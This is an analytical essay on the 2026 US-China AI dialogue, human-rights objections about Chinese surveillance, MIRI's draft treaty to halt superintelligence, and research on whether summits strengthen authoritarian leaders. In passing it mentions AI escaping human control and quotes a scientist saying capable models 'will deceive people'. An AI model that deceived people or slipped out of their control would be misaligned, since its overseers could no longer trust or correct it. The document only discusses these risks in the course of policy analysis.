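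American officials also tried to limit how Beijing could use the talks. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Guo presented the talks as part of an effort in which the United Nations should have a central role. Kratsios's statement gives other countries a reason to doubt any claim by Beijing that Washington has endorsed its programme for governing AI.

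### Shenzhen in November

Bessent added a new subject on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the two sides expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted by the Russian state agency Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

The assistance claim applies to this exchange more than to anything else in the talks. Chinese regulators already make companies test whether their models refuse politically sensitive questions. A better way to test whether a model will explain how to make a pathogen might also be a better way to test whether it will discuss Tiananmen. Beijing's gain depends on what the Americans share, which Bessent did not specify. The gain is likely to be small unless the exchange becomes much more technical than anyone has yet described, because the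 specialists who spoke to VOA did not expect the two governments to discuss technological cooperation, and researchers already publish many of their testing methods.

Washington wanted an AI dialogue with China but still restricted Chinese access to AI hardware. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent capacity. Chinese buyers can still get Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under licence (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Chinese surveillance developers have rented computing power from American cloud companies, but the rules were meant to keep an American lead and may do little about police systems that run on ordinary chips.

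Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the Chinese account, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The next day Trump went further, telling reporters that he and Xi were going to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", but nobody announced what the guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

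Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks contains this agreement. It therefore rests on Bessent's account, in which his wording varied between "any military decisions" and "no major military operation". A drone that picked its own target in a minor raid would break the first rule but not the second. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, welcomed the understanding but told VOA that it needed clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, because the Chinese military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. The assurance that Xi gave Joe Biden in 2024 covered only nuclear weapons, but he gave it publicly.

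It is unconfirmed whether the dialogue session due in November took place. Before the summit, VOA reported that officials would probably meet around or during APEC. *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (Head Topics, 2026) reports Bessent saying that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may have counted the leaders' own conversation as the session. Neither KJZZ's account of the trip nor the Straits Times report of Bessent's interview mentions a separate one. A "US-China Political Dialogue" met in Beijing on 12 November, but it was a different event about the relationship as a whole. The Communist Party's International Department led the Chinese side, and the Americans came from political parties, business and policy circles (News' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (2026)). There is therefore no public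 record of what an AI session discussed, or of whether anyone raised surveillance at one. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

The objection is hard to apply to the Shenzhen understanding. The understanding concerns the command of weapons, which has little to do with policing, and it has no text that could omit surveillance. It also gave legislators nothing to vote on, and neither the dialogue nor the incident channel needed a vote in Congress, so the objection could not have affected legislative approval in 2026. Critics could still publish, sign letters and hold hearings.

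### Yaqiu Wang's argument

Yaqiu Wang, a human-rights researcher, published the most developed criticism of the talks in the legal journal Lawfare on 25 June. She accepts that dangers such as military escalation, cyberattacks and loss of human control make some cooperation necessary, but she is concerned about whom Washington will hear from in the negotiations.

In the United States, she argues, courts, companies, journalists and campaign groups push AI policy in different directions. In China the state sets the policy. Experts may advise and citizens may complain within permitted limits, but no group outside the state can apply independent pressure. American negotiators will therefore come to the talks under competing domestic pressures, while their Chinese counterparts will present a single position.

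The public appears to support that position. Wang cites a survey by the accounting firm KPMG in which 69% of Chinese respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. She warns against taking such acceptance at face value, because the state removes much of the criticism. Censors have deleted articles that asked whether China was becoming an "AI island" cut off from the rest of the world. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, criticized facial recognition in the Beijing subway in 2019 and later warned that a national system of online identification would extend the state's control. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. At a Halloween parade in Shanghai in 2023, witnesses saw police question a man dressed as a surveillance camera, and the next year the city confined the festivities to designated venues.

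Wang also thinks that surveillance makes itself harder to oppose. To campaign against facial recognition, people have to find one another, communicate and act together, and facial recognition makes each of those steps easier for the police to see. This is one reason a negotiator can learn so little from the Chinese public's silence on surveillance.

She allows for exceptions. Chinese people do complain in public about scams and lost jobs, and a court recently ruled that a company could not dismiss a man on the grounds that AI had taken over his work. The state also restricts some harmful products, such as chatbots designed to create emotional dependence, but it decides for itself what counts as harmful. She concludes that a negotiation which treats Beijing's stated priorities as the full range of China's concerns "risks reinforcing the very system that suppresses those voices".

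Wang argues for most of these steps well but gives little support for the last one. Every government that negotiates with Beijing treats the state as speaking for the country, and she does not explain how an agreement about runaway AI systems would make a censor's work easier. One possible mechanism is that if Washington asks only Beijing which risks matter, the worries of people like Lao will be left out, and officials can then cite the joint text at home as evidence that China's AI problems are under control. That could happen, but the 2026 texts list no risks, so they would be poor evidence for that claim. Chinese citizens also share their government's interest in preventing an engineered pandemic, whether or not they are free to say so, and an agreement that helped to do that would protect Lao as much as the people who deleted her posts.

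Wang's request is also modest. She wants American policymakers to go into the talks with a clear understanding of state control in China. She does not propose a clause on surveillance or make one a condition of signing. Negotiators could largely meet her concern by consulting Chinese scholars and activists outside China before they set the agenda.

The Human Rights Foundation (2026) took up the argument a week later, on 2 July, crediting Wang's article. It urged "clear-eyed caution" about cooperation and said that agreeing on guardrails should not mean ignoring censorship, surveillance and repression. The short statement does not specify whether addressing these abuses would require a line in the agreement, a separate protest or new sanctions. Because it draws directly on Wang, it should not count as independent support for her argument.

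### The September letter and hearing

Many more organizations spoke up before Xi's visit in September, but about other things. On 16 September the group Chinese Human Rights Defenders, supported by 29 other organizations, published a letter to Xi. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *An Open Letter to Chinese Communist Party General Secretary Xi Jinping* (2026) gives the text, and the signatories include the World Uyghur Congress and Campaign for Uyghurs. They asked Xi to do four things before he arrived:

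- release political prisoners, among them the Uyghur scholars Ilham Tohti and Rahile Dawut;
- announce that he would repeal or amend repressive laws, such as Hong Kong's National Security Law of 2020;
- let exiles, including the Dalai Lama, visit their families and communities safely;
- promise that his delegation would not retaliate against protesters.

The letter does not mention AI. It mentions surveillance only in reference to signatories whom Chinese authorities or their proxies have watched in the United States. The Human Rights Foundation also published the letter, *Joint Open Letter to Xi Jinping* (2026), eleven weeks after its warning about AI guardrails.

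The letter did not object to the AI talks, but this is weak evidence that the signatories do not care about AI. They were writing to Xi, not to Trump, and they asked for steps he could have taken within a week, whereas dismantling a surveillance system would take longer. Campaign for Uyghurs had also published a long report on AI in Xinjiang. The letter does show that 30 organizations had an obvious occasion to object to the talks, two months after the press had reported that AI would be on the agenda, and used it to raise prisoners, laws and the safety of exiles instead.

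A day earlier, House Democrats had held a "shadow hearing", which a minority party arranges when it does not control the committees. Ro Khanna and Jim McGovern, the senior Democrats on the two congressional bodies that deal most closely with China and human rights, convened it. Its title called for human rights to be on Trump's agenda with Xi, so the complaint was that the summit as a whole would neglect rights. Wang was a witness, and *Statement of Yaqiu Wang* (Wang, 2026) describes the sentence of more than seven years that a Hong Kong court had just given Chow Hang-tung for organizing Tiananmen vigils, and the arrest of an activist in Tibet who had shown someone a photograph of the Dalai Lama. She did not mention AI, although she had published her article on the AI talks less than three months before. Other witnesses may have mentioned it.

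Of these critics, only Wang and the Human Rights Foundation addressed the AI talks directly, and both accepted cooperation with conditions. The 30 organizations and the two House Democrats were concerned with human rights in general, and none of them opposed an AI agreement as such. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the Uyghur groups publish a great deal about China and may have commented on the talks elsewhere. But none of these critics made the strong form of the objection at the moments when one would most expect it.

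### Whether the talks weakened pressure on human rights

If the displacement claim held for these talks, American pressure on human rights should have fallen after May 2026, or at the earliest while officials were preparing for the Beijing summit. According to Wang's testimony, the decline began much earlier. She told the hearing that the network of American-funded groups that document abuses in China had shrunk sharply in the 20 months since the Trump administration took office in January 2025. Freedom House, a pro-democracy organization where she used to work, lost more than 80% of its programmes. Congress saved some of the money for 2026, but not enough to undo the damage.

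As an example of the harm, she described a Chinese journalist who had fled to Thailand and was applying for resettlement with Freedom House's help. Even without an AI agreement, the funding stopped, the programme closed, and he now faces possible deportation to China.

The official accounts of summits changed between 2017 and 2026. On Trump's first visit to China, in 2017, the White House recorded that he and Xi "had a frank exchange of views on human rights issues", in a fact sheet that The American Presidency Project keeps online. This was standard diplomatic language and bound nobody. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), on the agreement that the two presidents reached in South Korea, opens with fentanyl, rare earths and semiconductors. The account of the May 2026 visit, the next by an American president, records no exchange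 on human rights. It doesn't mention AI either, so the White House can hardly have dropped the subject of rights to protect a passage on AI.

Trade would be a more likely reason than AI for the administration to say so little about human rights in China. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the administration has a truce with Beijing that runs to 10 January 2027 and a deal to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. It has much more at stake in these than in an incident channel that nobody has yet used publicly. But fear of upsetting Beijing does not explain everything, since the administration was prepared to tighten chip controls three days before a summit. The simplest reading is that it cares little about human rights in China and would have said as little about them without the AI talks.

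The talks could still do harm later. A future president or Congress that wanted to revive sanctions over Xinjiang might hesitate if Beijing threatened to close the incident channel in return. Nothing of that kind has come to light, but the talks are only months old.

Those who defend silence face a more immediate difficulty. They rely on a parallel human rights track, which in the United States is weaker than it was when the Geneva talks opened in 2024. Wang told the Democrats that the American retreat leaves Beijing more room to promote an idea of human rights built on "government-to-government dialogue", without independent groups. The AI dialogue is also held only between governments, and it would be easier to defend if outside groups still had the means to do their work. Wang proposed to Congress hearings on the cancelled grants, new money for programmes on China and steady diplomatic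 attention to persecution and censorship. None of these would require Washington to reopen anything it has agreed with Beijing on AI.

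## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence, and how safety advocates answer the objection

The AI talks of 2026 have so far committed the two governments to very little, so the talks' silence on surveillance has not mattered much. An agreement that really constrained AI would be a harder test of the objection. The most detailed proposal for one is a draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, until it can be done safely. The researchers think this could take decades.

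### How the halt would work

Scher and colleagues believe that nobody yet knows how to ensure that an AI system far more capable than people would act in people's interests, and that a single failure could be irreversible. They think a country that stopped alone would achieve little. If the United States paused, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They therefore want a worldwide halt led by the United States and China, the two countries that are ahead.

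Member states would form a coalition under an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. The council would act by consensus, and each of its members could veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would do the daily work of inspection and record-keeping.

The first limits apply to training, in which a model learns from data. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, but models have generally become more capable as developers have used more computation to train them. Scher and colleagues therefore use computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), as a stand-in for capability.

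| Computation used in training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer discloses code and data; American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of models older than the agreement | Prohibited above 10²³ FLOP |

The top limit is low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times that much computation to train V3, a model near the state of the art in mid-2025. The technical body could grant exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

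Large-scale training takes thousands of specialized chips that few companies make, so verification starts with the chips. Within 120 days, members would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a set that cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of electricity use would help establish what the chips were doing, and the technical body would track new chips from the factory onwards.

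A limit on computation alone would not hold for long, because better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training and better AI chips. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations. Members would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. If a state went ahead regardless, the others would begin with measures such as sanctions and could resort to sabotage or military strikes.

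No government has taken up the plan, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a sister version, warns that its writers are not policymakers. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues for a halt. On 8 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out even a pause because "the Chinese won't pause", as quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

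### Where the draft leaves surveillance

Before presenting the treaty, Scher and colleagues list dangers that arise when people use AI as a tool, including economic disruption, war, cyberattacks, biological weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda and "police-state oppression". They think the last three could concentrate power to an extreme degree. But they judge that humanity "can probably survive" all of these dangers, and they consider them less serious than AI escaping human control. None of the treaty's fifteen articles limits or condemns state surveillance, so it is a silent agreement.

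The draft treaty would leave present surveillance systems running. Owners could keep using existing AI models, which Scher and colleagues offer as a reason for countries to join. They would also encourage research on particular applications as long as it does not advance general abilities. In a note on their definition of AI, they say it should not cover "obviously-safe" systems such as spellcheck or image recognition. Facial recognition is a kind of image recognition. They meant that such systems pose no risk of superintelligence, and they are right about that, but facial recognition is not safe for Uyghurs at police checkpoints.

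The treaty would not affect the IJOP in Xinjiang or much of the newer work on language models that monitor opinion in Uyghur and Tibetan. A laboratory could spend a week adapting an existing model to a small language on sixteen H100s before it reached the reporting threshold.

For a larger police model, between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the Chinese developer would need written approval from an American inspector. The treaty could therefore put an American official's signature on a Chinese police project, which the agreements of 2026 could not. The inspector would check that the code used only approved techniques, and no article requires him to ask what the model is for. Either country's inspectors could refuse, so in principle Washington could block such a model, but if it did so on human-rights grounds, Beijing could start refusing American projects.

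The draft may also give China more chips. Washington restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, whereas the technical body would by default allow sales between members. Scher and colleagues do not make clear whether the United States could keep its own controls. A 2025 opinion article in the South China Morning Post called for a treaty that would restrict AI only when models came close to posing global threats, and explicitly suggested that the two countries could then govern computing power on equal terms instead of through controls imposed by one side. Beijing would reasonably want something in return for accepting limits. But chips that run existing models can run them for the police, so the assistance claim is much stronger against this kind of agreement than against an incident hotline.

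Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual path to the treaty, starting with a joint declaration in which the two heads of state would promise not to use AI for "certain banned purposes". They do not name the purposes, so an American negotiator could propose ethnic profiling as one of them.

Human-rights and Uyghur organizations do not appear to have responded publicly to the draft, and its defenders do not answer Yaqiu Wang or the Human Rights Foundation by name. Safety advocates have still made arguments that amount to replies, and the concerns of rights advocates suggest how those advocates would respond.

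### Whether extinction outranks repression

The ranking in the draft is a reply to the objection. A government can fall and its prisoners can go free, but extinction is permanent and would also kill the people under surveillance. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would far exceed the risk governments accept from nuclear power. They cite a 2023 survey of people who had published at top AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task.

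A rights advocate can accept the ranking and still object to the silence on surveillance. If one harm is worse than another, we have reason to deal with it first when we cannot deal with both, but not to leave the lesser harm out of a text that could cover both. The reply therefore also depends on the premise that a clause on surveillance would put the agreement at risk.

Given that premise, the argument is strong. Suppose an agreement would cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and a clause on surveillance had a one-in-ten chance of making Beijing walk away. Adding the clause would then lead to eight million expected deaths (0.01 × 0.1 × 8 billion people). A clause that Beijing signed and then ignored could not do enough good to justify that. But someone who thought the agreement would cut the risk by only a thousandth of a percentage point would expect 8,000 deaths, and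 might accept that if the clause offered real help to the millions of people in Xinjiang. These numbers are invented, but any senator voting on a silent treaty would need some estimate of the real ones.

If a tiny change in the risk of extinction outweighs a clause on surveillance, it also outweighs a ban on goods made with forced labour, should Beijing ever demand an end to the ban as a condition of staying in the agreement. That should worry advocates who use this reply. They answer none of the four claims, because they accept that silence may do harm and argue only that the harm is worth it. Their reply also gives officials a motive to do exactly what the displacement claim predicts.

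The draft treaty partly limits China's ability to use its membership as leverage against sanctions. It does not bar members from sanctioning each other over human rights. To leave, a member would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it would still face military action if it then tried to build superintelligence. Threatening to quit over a sanctions bill would therefore be risky for Beijing. It could still apply pressure from inside, for example by telling its inspectors to hold up American training runs.

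### Whether Beijing would sign anything wider

The second premise is usually assumed. No one quoted here has shown that Beijing would refuse an AI agreement because it mentioned surveillance, but several writers argue for keeping the subject narrow. In *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (The Korea Times, 2026), Bloomberg Opinion columnist Catherine Thorbecke opposes any package deal. She wants the AI talks kept separate from the economic contest between the United States and China, and thinks the realistic aim is guardrails "both sides can live with". In her account, Beijing mainly worries that Washington will use AI safety to hold back Chinese technology. She cites a warning to that effect from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, and Xi Jinping's complaint in July about "overstretching the national security concept".

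The Center for American Progress, a think tank, likewise wanted the two governments to begin with a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat" and widen it later. Scher and colleagues say that an agreement must accommodate the strategic interests of both powers. Together, these points make a reasonable case for leaving surveillance out. A government that already suspects safety talks are a trap would see a clause on Xinjiang as proof. Washington might object too, since Beijing would insist that the clause bind both sides and, as Scher and colleagues note, the US government conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans.

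The record does not fully support the claim that only a treaty silent on surveillance could succeed. China's co-sponsorship of the 2024 UN resolution on AI suggests that Beijing will accept general, unenforceable language about rights. It would presumably refuse a clause if others could check its compliance.

MIRI's draft also asks a lot of China. Beijing would have to admit American inspectors to its data centres and let its citizens report state secrets to an international agency. It would have to promise not to jail those who do or harass their families, and to accept other countries giving them asylum. These are real human-rights commitments, although they protect only people who report breaches of the AI rules. Anyone who believes the Communist Party might agree to all this cannot be certain it would reject a sentence about surveillance. Scher and colleagues could fairly respond that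 each of these demands serves verification, which China would want for its own protection, while a surveillance clause would bring China nothing.

The other difficulty is that if negotiators leave surveillance out to get a signature, everyone alive benefits, but the harm falls on Uyghurs, Tibetans and Chinese dissidents, who are not represented in the negotiations and cannot safely object. This objection is weaker if the clause was never obtainable, because then the omission deprives them of nothing. It is stronger if the omission is part of a wider silence about surveillance. A fair version of the narrow-text reply would therefore include help for those people, such as funding for groups that document abuses. Washington has been cutting that funding.

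A narrow text helps answer the definition claim but does not by itself answer the other three. Scher and colleagues open their definitions with "for the purposes of this Agreement", which makes it harder to cite them elsewhere as a complete account of what makes AI dangerous. But their draft also lets the head of the technical body decide which activities are "safe" enough for an exception to the training limits. If the head approved a system that police then used, Beijing could truthfully say that an international authority had found it safe. A negotiator could prevent this by replacing "safe" with a phrase such as "unlikely to lead to superintelligence".

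### Self-interest and approval

Many advocates see an agreement as a bargain between rivals that expresses no opinion of how either governs, like Washington's nuclear treaties with Moscow. The Center for American Progress makes this argument while describing a Chinese Communist Party that has crushed any challenge to its power, including from Tibetans and Uyghurs, and a country that leads the world in exporting surveillance equipment. But a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the party too, and the party probably thinks such a system is most likely to come from an American company in a hurry. Chinese cooperation would then be "a cold-blooded calculation in the service of regime preservation".

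*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, goes further and predicts that leaders who expected superintelligence to kill them and their children would "sincerely stick to a treaty", though the treaty would still need monitoring. Thorbecke is more cautious. She quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who thinks self-interest will drive both countries' decisions on safety, and she wants each country to be able to see what the other is doing.

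This reply needs evidence that Beijing is afraid, which MIRI's July 2026 memo on China tries to supply. Besides the statements on nuclear weapons and "a runaway wild horse", it quotes Xi telling a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in 2025 that reckless competition among countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious threat that people ignore. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who helps lead China's AI safety institute, has said that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people".

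The memo shows that the fear is respectable in China and that Xi is willing to voice it. It is weaker evidence of what China would sign, since MIRI set out to collect promising statements, some from scientists who do not make policy. None of the officials it quotes endorses a halt. Xi asked for laws, monitoring and emergency systems that would keep AI under control and "prevent abuses and malicious use". Given how Chinese standards define safety, officials could count help with a peaceful protest as an abuse. The memo does not comment on the phrase or mention surveillance. These omissions are a small example of what the definition claim predicts, and they come from people who have no wish to help a censor.

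The argument from self-interest partly answers the claim that an agreement would give Beijing recognition. If Washington says publicly that it is signing out of fear, the agreement need not express approval, and other governments would find it harder to present it as praise. But Beijing would gain standing from its position in the agreement whatever anyone's motives were. MIRI's draft would make China one of two founding members of a body that decides who may train large AI models anywhere in the coalition, which would give it far more standing than being called an "AI superpower" on television.

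"Regime preservation" may give the party a reason to sign, but it also supports the objection. If the party signs to stay in power, the agreement helps preserve the government that detains Uyghurs. The best response is that a runaway AI would harm the prisoners too rather than free them.

The Center for American Progress speaks plainly about repression and still supports an agreement that doesn't mention surveillance. None of its five proposals for the September talks concerned surveillance. One has some bearing on the assistance claim, because it asked both countries to publish their best research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The think tank considered whether this would help Chinese competitors and decided that the benefit to safety outweighed this risk, even if only the Americans published. It did not consider that better methods of controlling models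 might also help Chinese companies censor them, as human feedback already has. However, the proposal would add only a little to what researchers publish anyway.

### Whether a halt would prevent permanent repression

The most ambitious reply is that the halt itself protects people from repression. Scher and colleagues consider whether their plan would enable authoritarianism and answer that the present course is much more dangerous. If someone builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, those owners, perhaps between one and ten people, might gain unrivalled economic and military power, and it might never be possible to remove them. The treaty would prevent this while it lasted, and governments could refuse to lift it until they had dealt with the concentration of power.

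Scher and colleagues were mainly thinking of a private company, but their argument applies at least as well to Beijing. A police state today depends on many people, including police officers, censors and prosecutors, and some of them leak documents, hesitate or flee. If AI could do all their work, the government would no longer need their cooperation. The surveillance Wang describes makes opposition to it harder to organize, and it might then become impossible to reverse. An agreement that prevented this would help someone in Xinjiang more than any sentence about human rights.

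But although the treaty would prevent a worse future, it would do nothing for people the police already watch. Because the draft encourages narrow AI applications, Chinese companies could keep improving facial recognition and the software that flags suspects. A state that rules a region through camps and checkpoints could continue to do so for decades under a halt.

The essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against a pause, claiming that the global institutions needed to enforce one would "unacceptably increase the risk of permanent global tyranny". It also expresses doubt that anyone could establish an effective global pause. The charge of tyranny looks exaggerated for MIRI's draft as long as the Executive Council consists of two rivals, because each could veto an abuse of power by the other. The risk would be greater if they colluded. A subtler problem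 is that lifting the halt would also need consensus, so China could keep it in place after the danger from AI had passed, perhaps because it was behind. Any country that left the treaty would risk an attack.

This reply deals with one part of the assistance claim, since the treaty would deny the Chinese state the most powerful tool it could have. It does not cover the help that would come through chips, and it does not address recognition, definition or displacement.

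### How a police state could use the verification system

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse parts of their system, including the centralization of AI infrastructure, the monitoring of training and the tracking of researchers. They think narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries would reduce the danger. All their examples of similar powers that governments already hold come from the United States, where courts and newspapers can expose abuse. They do not discuss how the safeguards would work in China.

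How much the system would help the police depends on what it monitors, and chips are the least worrying case. The police would learn nothing about any citizen from knowing that a data centre is running an old model and not training a new one, and the Chinese state can already inspect any data centre in China. Foreign inspectors might learn a little about Chinese surveillance. Beijing could limit this, because the draft allows them less physical access to sites that matter to national security, and a police data centre might well qualify.

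The treaty would put researchers in more danger. Each member would have to penalize banned research, and the ban also covers teaching and publishing it. Scher and colleagues say the penalties may need to be severe. China can already jail scientists on vague charges, but foreign governments can protest. Under the treaty, Beijing could accuse a dissident scientist of banned AI research and say it was enforcing the treaty, and foreign governments would have to find out whether the charge was true before they could object.

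The interview provisions would apply outside China too. American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, and the technical body could monitor where people with relevant skills work. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies and about 70,000 people attend the top conferences. Some are bound to be Chinese or Uyghur émigrés with relatives in China. An interview with a Chinese official about their work could feel like a threat, even if every question were proper. Inside China, the draft lets the researcher's own government oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, so a Chinese scientist might have to answer an American's questions with a Chinese official in the room.

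Whistleblowers would depend on two clauses that conflict. One requires the technical body to protect their identities, and the other requires it to pass all the information it receives to Washington and Beijing unfiltered. Read literally, the second would send a Chinese engineer's report to the government the engineer had reported. Scher and colleagues surely did not intend this, and a lawyer could fix it in one line. The remedy for mistreated whistleblowers would be harder to fix. Mistreatment would violate the treaty, but the Executive Council would have to determine that a violation had occurred, and it acts by consensus, so China could apparently block a finding against itself.

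Negotiators could reduce most of these risks without mentioning surveillance in general. Staff from third countries could carry out the interviews, émigrés could have the right to refuse a Chinese official, and an independent panel could hear complaints about whistleblowers. Beijing might resist, but it could not dismiss these changes as unrelated, because they concern how the AI agreement itself works. They would partly answer the assistance claim.

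Monitoring of ordinary users would be the hardest to contain, and Scher and colleagues wanted to avoid it. They would ban research partly because, without a ban, efficient methods would eventually make even home computers dangerous, and they think monitoring those would be wrong. They designed the treaty for the AI of 2025, when it was enough to watch for new training. Once a model can do serious harm or help build its successor, they write, governments would also have to control how people use it, which "would require more invasive measures". By September 2026, according to the Center for American Progress, a leading AI company was saying that models had begun to contribute to developing their successors. A halt negotiated now might therefore need some check on what people ask AI systems to do. In China, the state would run that check, and it already requires chatbots to refuse political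 questions.

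## Studies of whether diplomacy and treaties strengthen authoritarian governments

According to the recognition claim, an AI agreement would strengthen the Chinese government even if nothing in the text helped its police. Political scientists have tested similar predictions about presidential visits, foreign criticism and human-rights treaties. But they mean different things by legitimacy. Some measure whether a leader stays in office, while others measure what citizens think of their government or how other countries treat it. A government can improve on one of these measures without improving on the others.

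### State visits and survival in office

The best evidence for the claim comes from Malis and Smith (2020), in *State Visits and Leader Survival*, who examined whether meeting the US president helps foreign leaders keep power. In their theory, a president spends scarce time on a foreign leader in the hope of a later concession, such as a trade deal or a vote at the United Nations. If the leader falls first, the president gets nothing and may look foolish. Leaving aside any effect of the visit on the leader's chances, it is worth making when

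p × concession > cost of time + (1 − p) × embarrassment

where p is the probability that the leader survives. If the concession is worth 10, the time 2 and the embarrassment 3, the president should go only if p is above about 38%. Opponents at home know that the president has intelligence agencies, so they take the visit as a sign that their leader is stronger than he looked. Some who would have joined a coup or a protest then hold back, because a failed challenge brings punishment.

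The president's opinion of the leader doesn't affect this calculation, because a friendly leader's survival is worth the same to Washington with or without a visit. The visit shows confidence that the leader will last, and it can work even if the president plainly despises him. That confidence is different from standing as a responsible power.

Malis and Smith tested the theory on visits between US presidents and foreign leaders, in both directions, from 1960 to 2013. Their main analysis covers 1,156 leaders and 955 removals from office. It controls for the economy, the leader's age, elections, protests, purges, and American trade, aid and alliances. Leaders who met the president had a 51% to 70% lower yearly risk of removal, depending on the type of visit and the statistical model. Visits reduced the risk of coups, revolts and other irregular removals more than the risk of removal under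 a country's normal rules. For a president's trip to the leader's own country, the estimates imply that the risk of irregular removal fell by 83% and the risk of regular removal by 58%. But only 182 removals were irregular, and the data are also consistent with a cut of only about 20% in the risk of irregular removal.

Visits helped leaders more when they had recently faced unrest, and helped most where Washington was especially critical of a country's human-rights record. Malis and Smith reason that a visit to such a leader is surprising and shows that Washington thinks it must deal with him. This weakens the argument that criticizing Xi's record would cancel what he gains from a summit. However, the test measured criticism in official American reporting, not the president's remarks at the meeting, so the effect of a public rebuke with the host present is still unknown.

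The United States can also get concessions in return for recognition. In the year after a visit, recipients voted more closely with the United States in the UN General Assembly and bought more American goods. Malis and Smith's later model, *Quid Pro Quo Diplomacy* (2024), starts from the observation that leaders often make concessions to win public shows of foreign support. In 2026 Washington obtained aircraft orders and farm purchases around its summits with Xi, but it might have asked for the release of prisoners instead.

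The main doubt about these results is that presidents prefer to meet leaders who are already secure, so visits could predict survival without causing it. Malis and Smith reply that, if this fully explained the link, visits would predict survival less well during unrest, when survival is hardest to foresee, but they predict it better. This reply is not decisive. Barack Obama received King Abdullah of Jordan in May 2011, amid months of protests, and the king stayed in power, but American intelligence may have known that he would. Yearly data may also exaggerate the effect, since a leader who falls in February has had little time to visit Washington that year. Malis and Smith found consistent results in a further test that used the different priorities of first-term and second-term presidents. A real effect is therefore likely, though it may be smaller than the main estimates.

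Xi differs from many leaders in the data. Senior Chinese officials, who are best placed to remove him, probably know far more about his position than they could learn from seeing him shake hands with Trump. According to the theory, a visit's effect depends on surprise, and two or three meetings a year are less surprising than a single unexpected one. The data show which leaders stayed in office but not how they treated their people afterwards.

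Goldsmith, Horiuchi and Matush (2021), in *Does Public Diplomacy Sway Foreign Public Opinion?*, found that the public events around a high-level visit raise approval of the visiting leader in the host country. These events include joint press conferences, receptions and trips to historic sites, according to Dartmouth's *Study* (2021), a university summary of the research. Such approval is a form of legitimacy abroad, but it comes from the host country's public, whereas the recognition claim is more concerned with other governments.

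### How Chinese citizens react to foreign criticism

Jamie Gruffydd-Jones, a political scientist at the University of Kent, has found that foreign criticism can strengthen the Chinese government's legitimacy, meaning how satisfied citizens are with their government and its treatment of their rights. Advocates who want democracies to speak up about surveillance usually assume that such criticism weakens the government it targets.

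Gruffydd-Jones (2018), in *Citizens and Condemnation*, collected 1,337 instances of foreign pressure on China over human rights between 1979 and 2011 and found that the party's newspaper, the People's Daily, had reported 228 of them. Criticism from the United States was more than twice as likely to appear as criticism from other Western sources, and criticism from elsewhere hardly appeared. After the violence of July 2009 in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, Turkish ministers called the crackdown "genocide", but Chinese state media did not report the accusation. The newspaper also preferred general complaints and almost never printed criticism that gave new details of particular victims.

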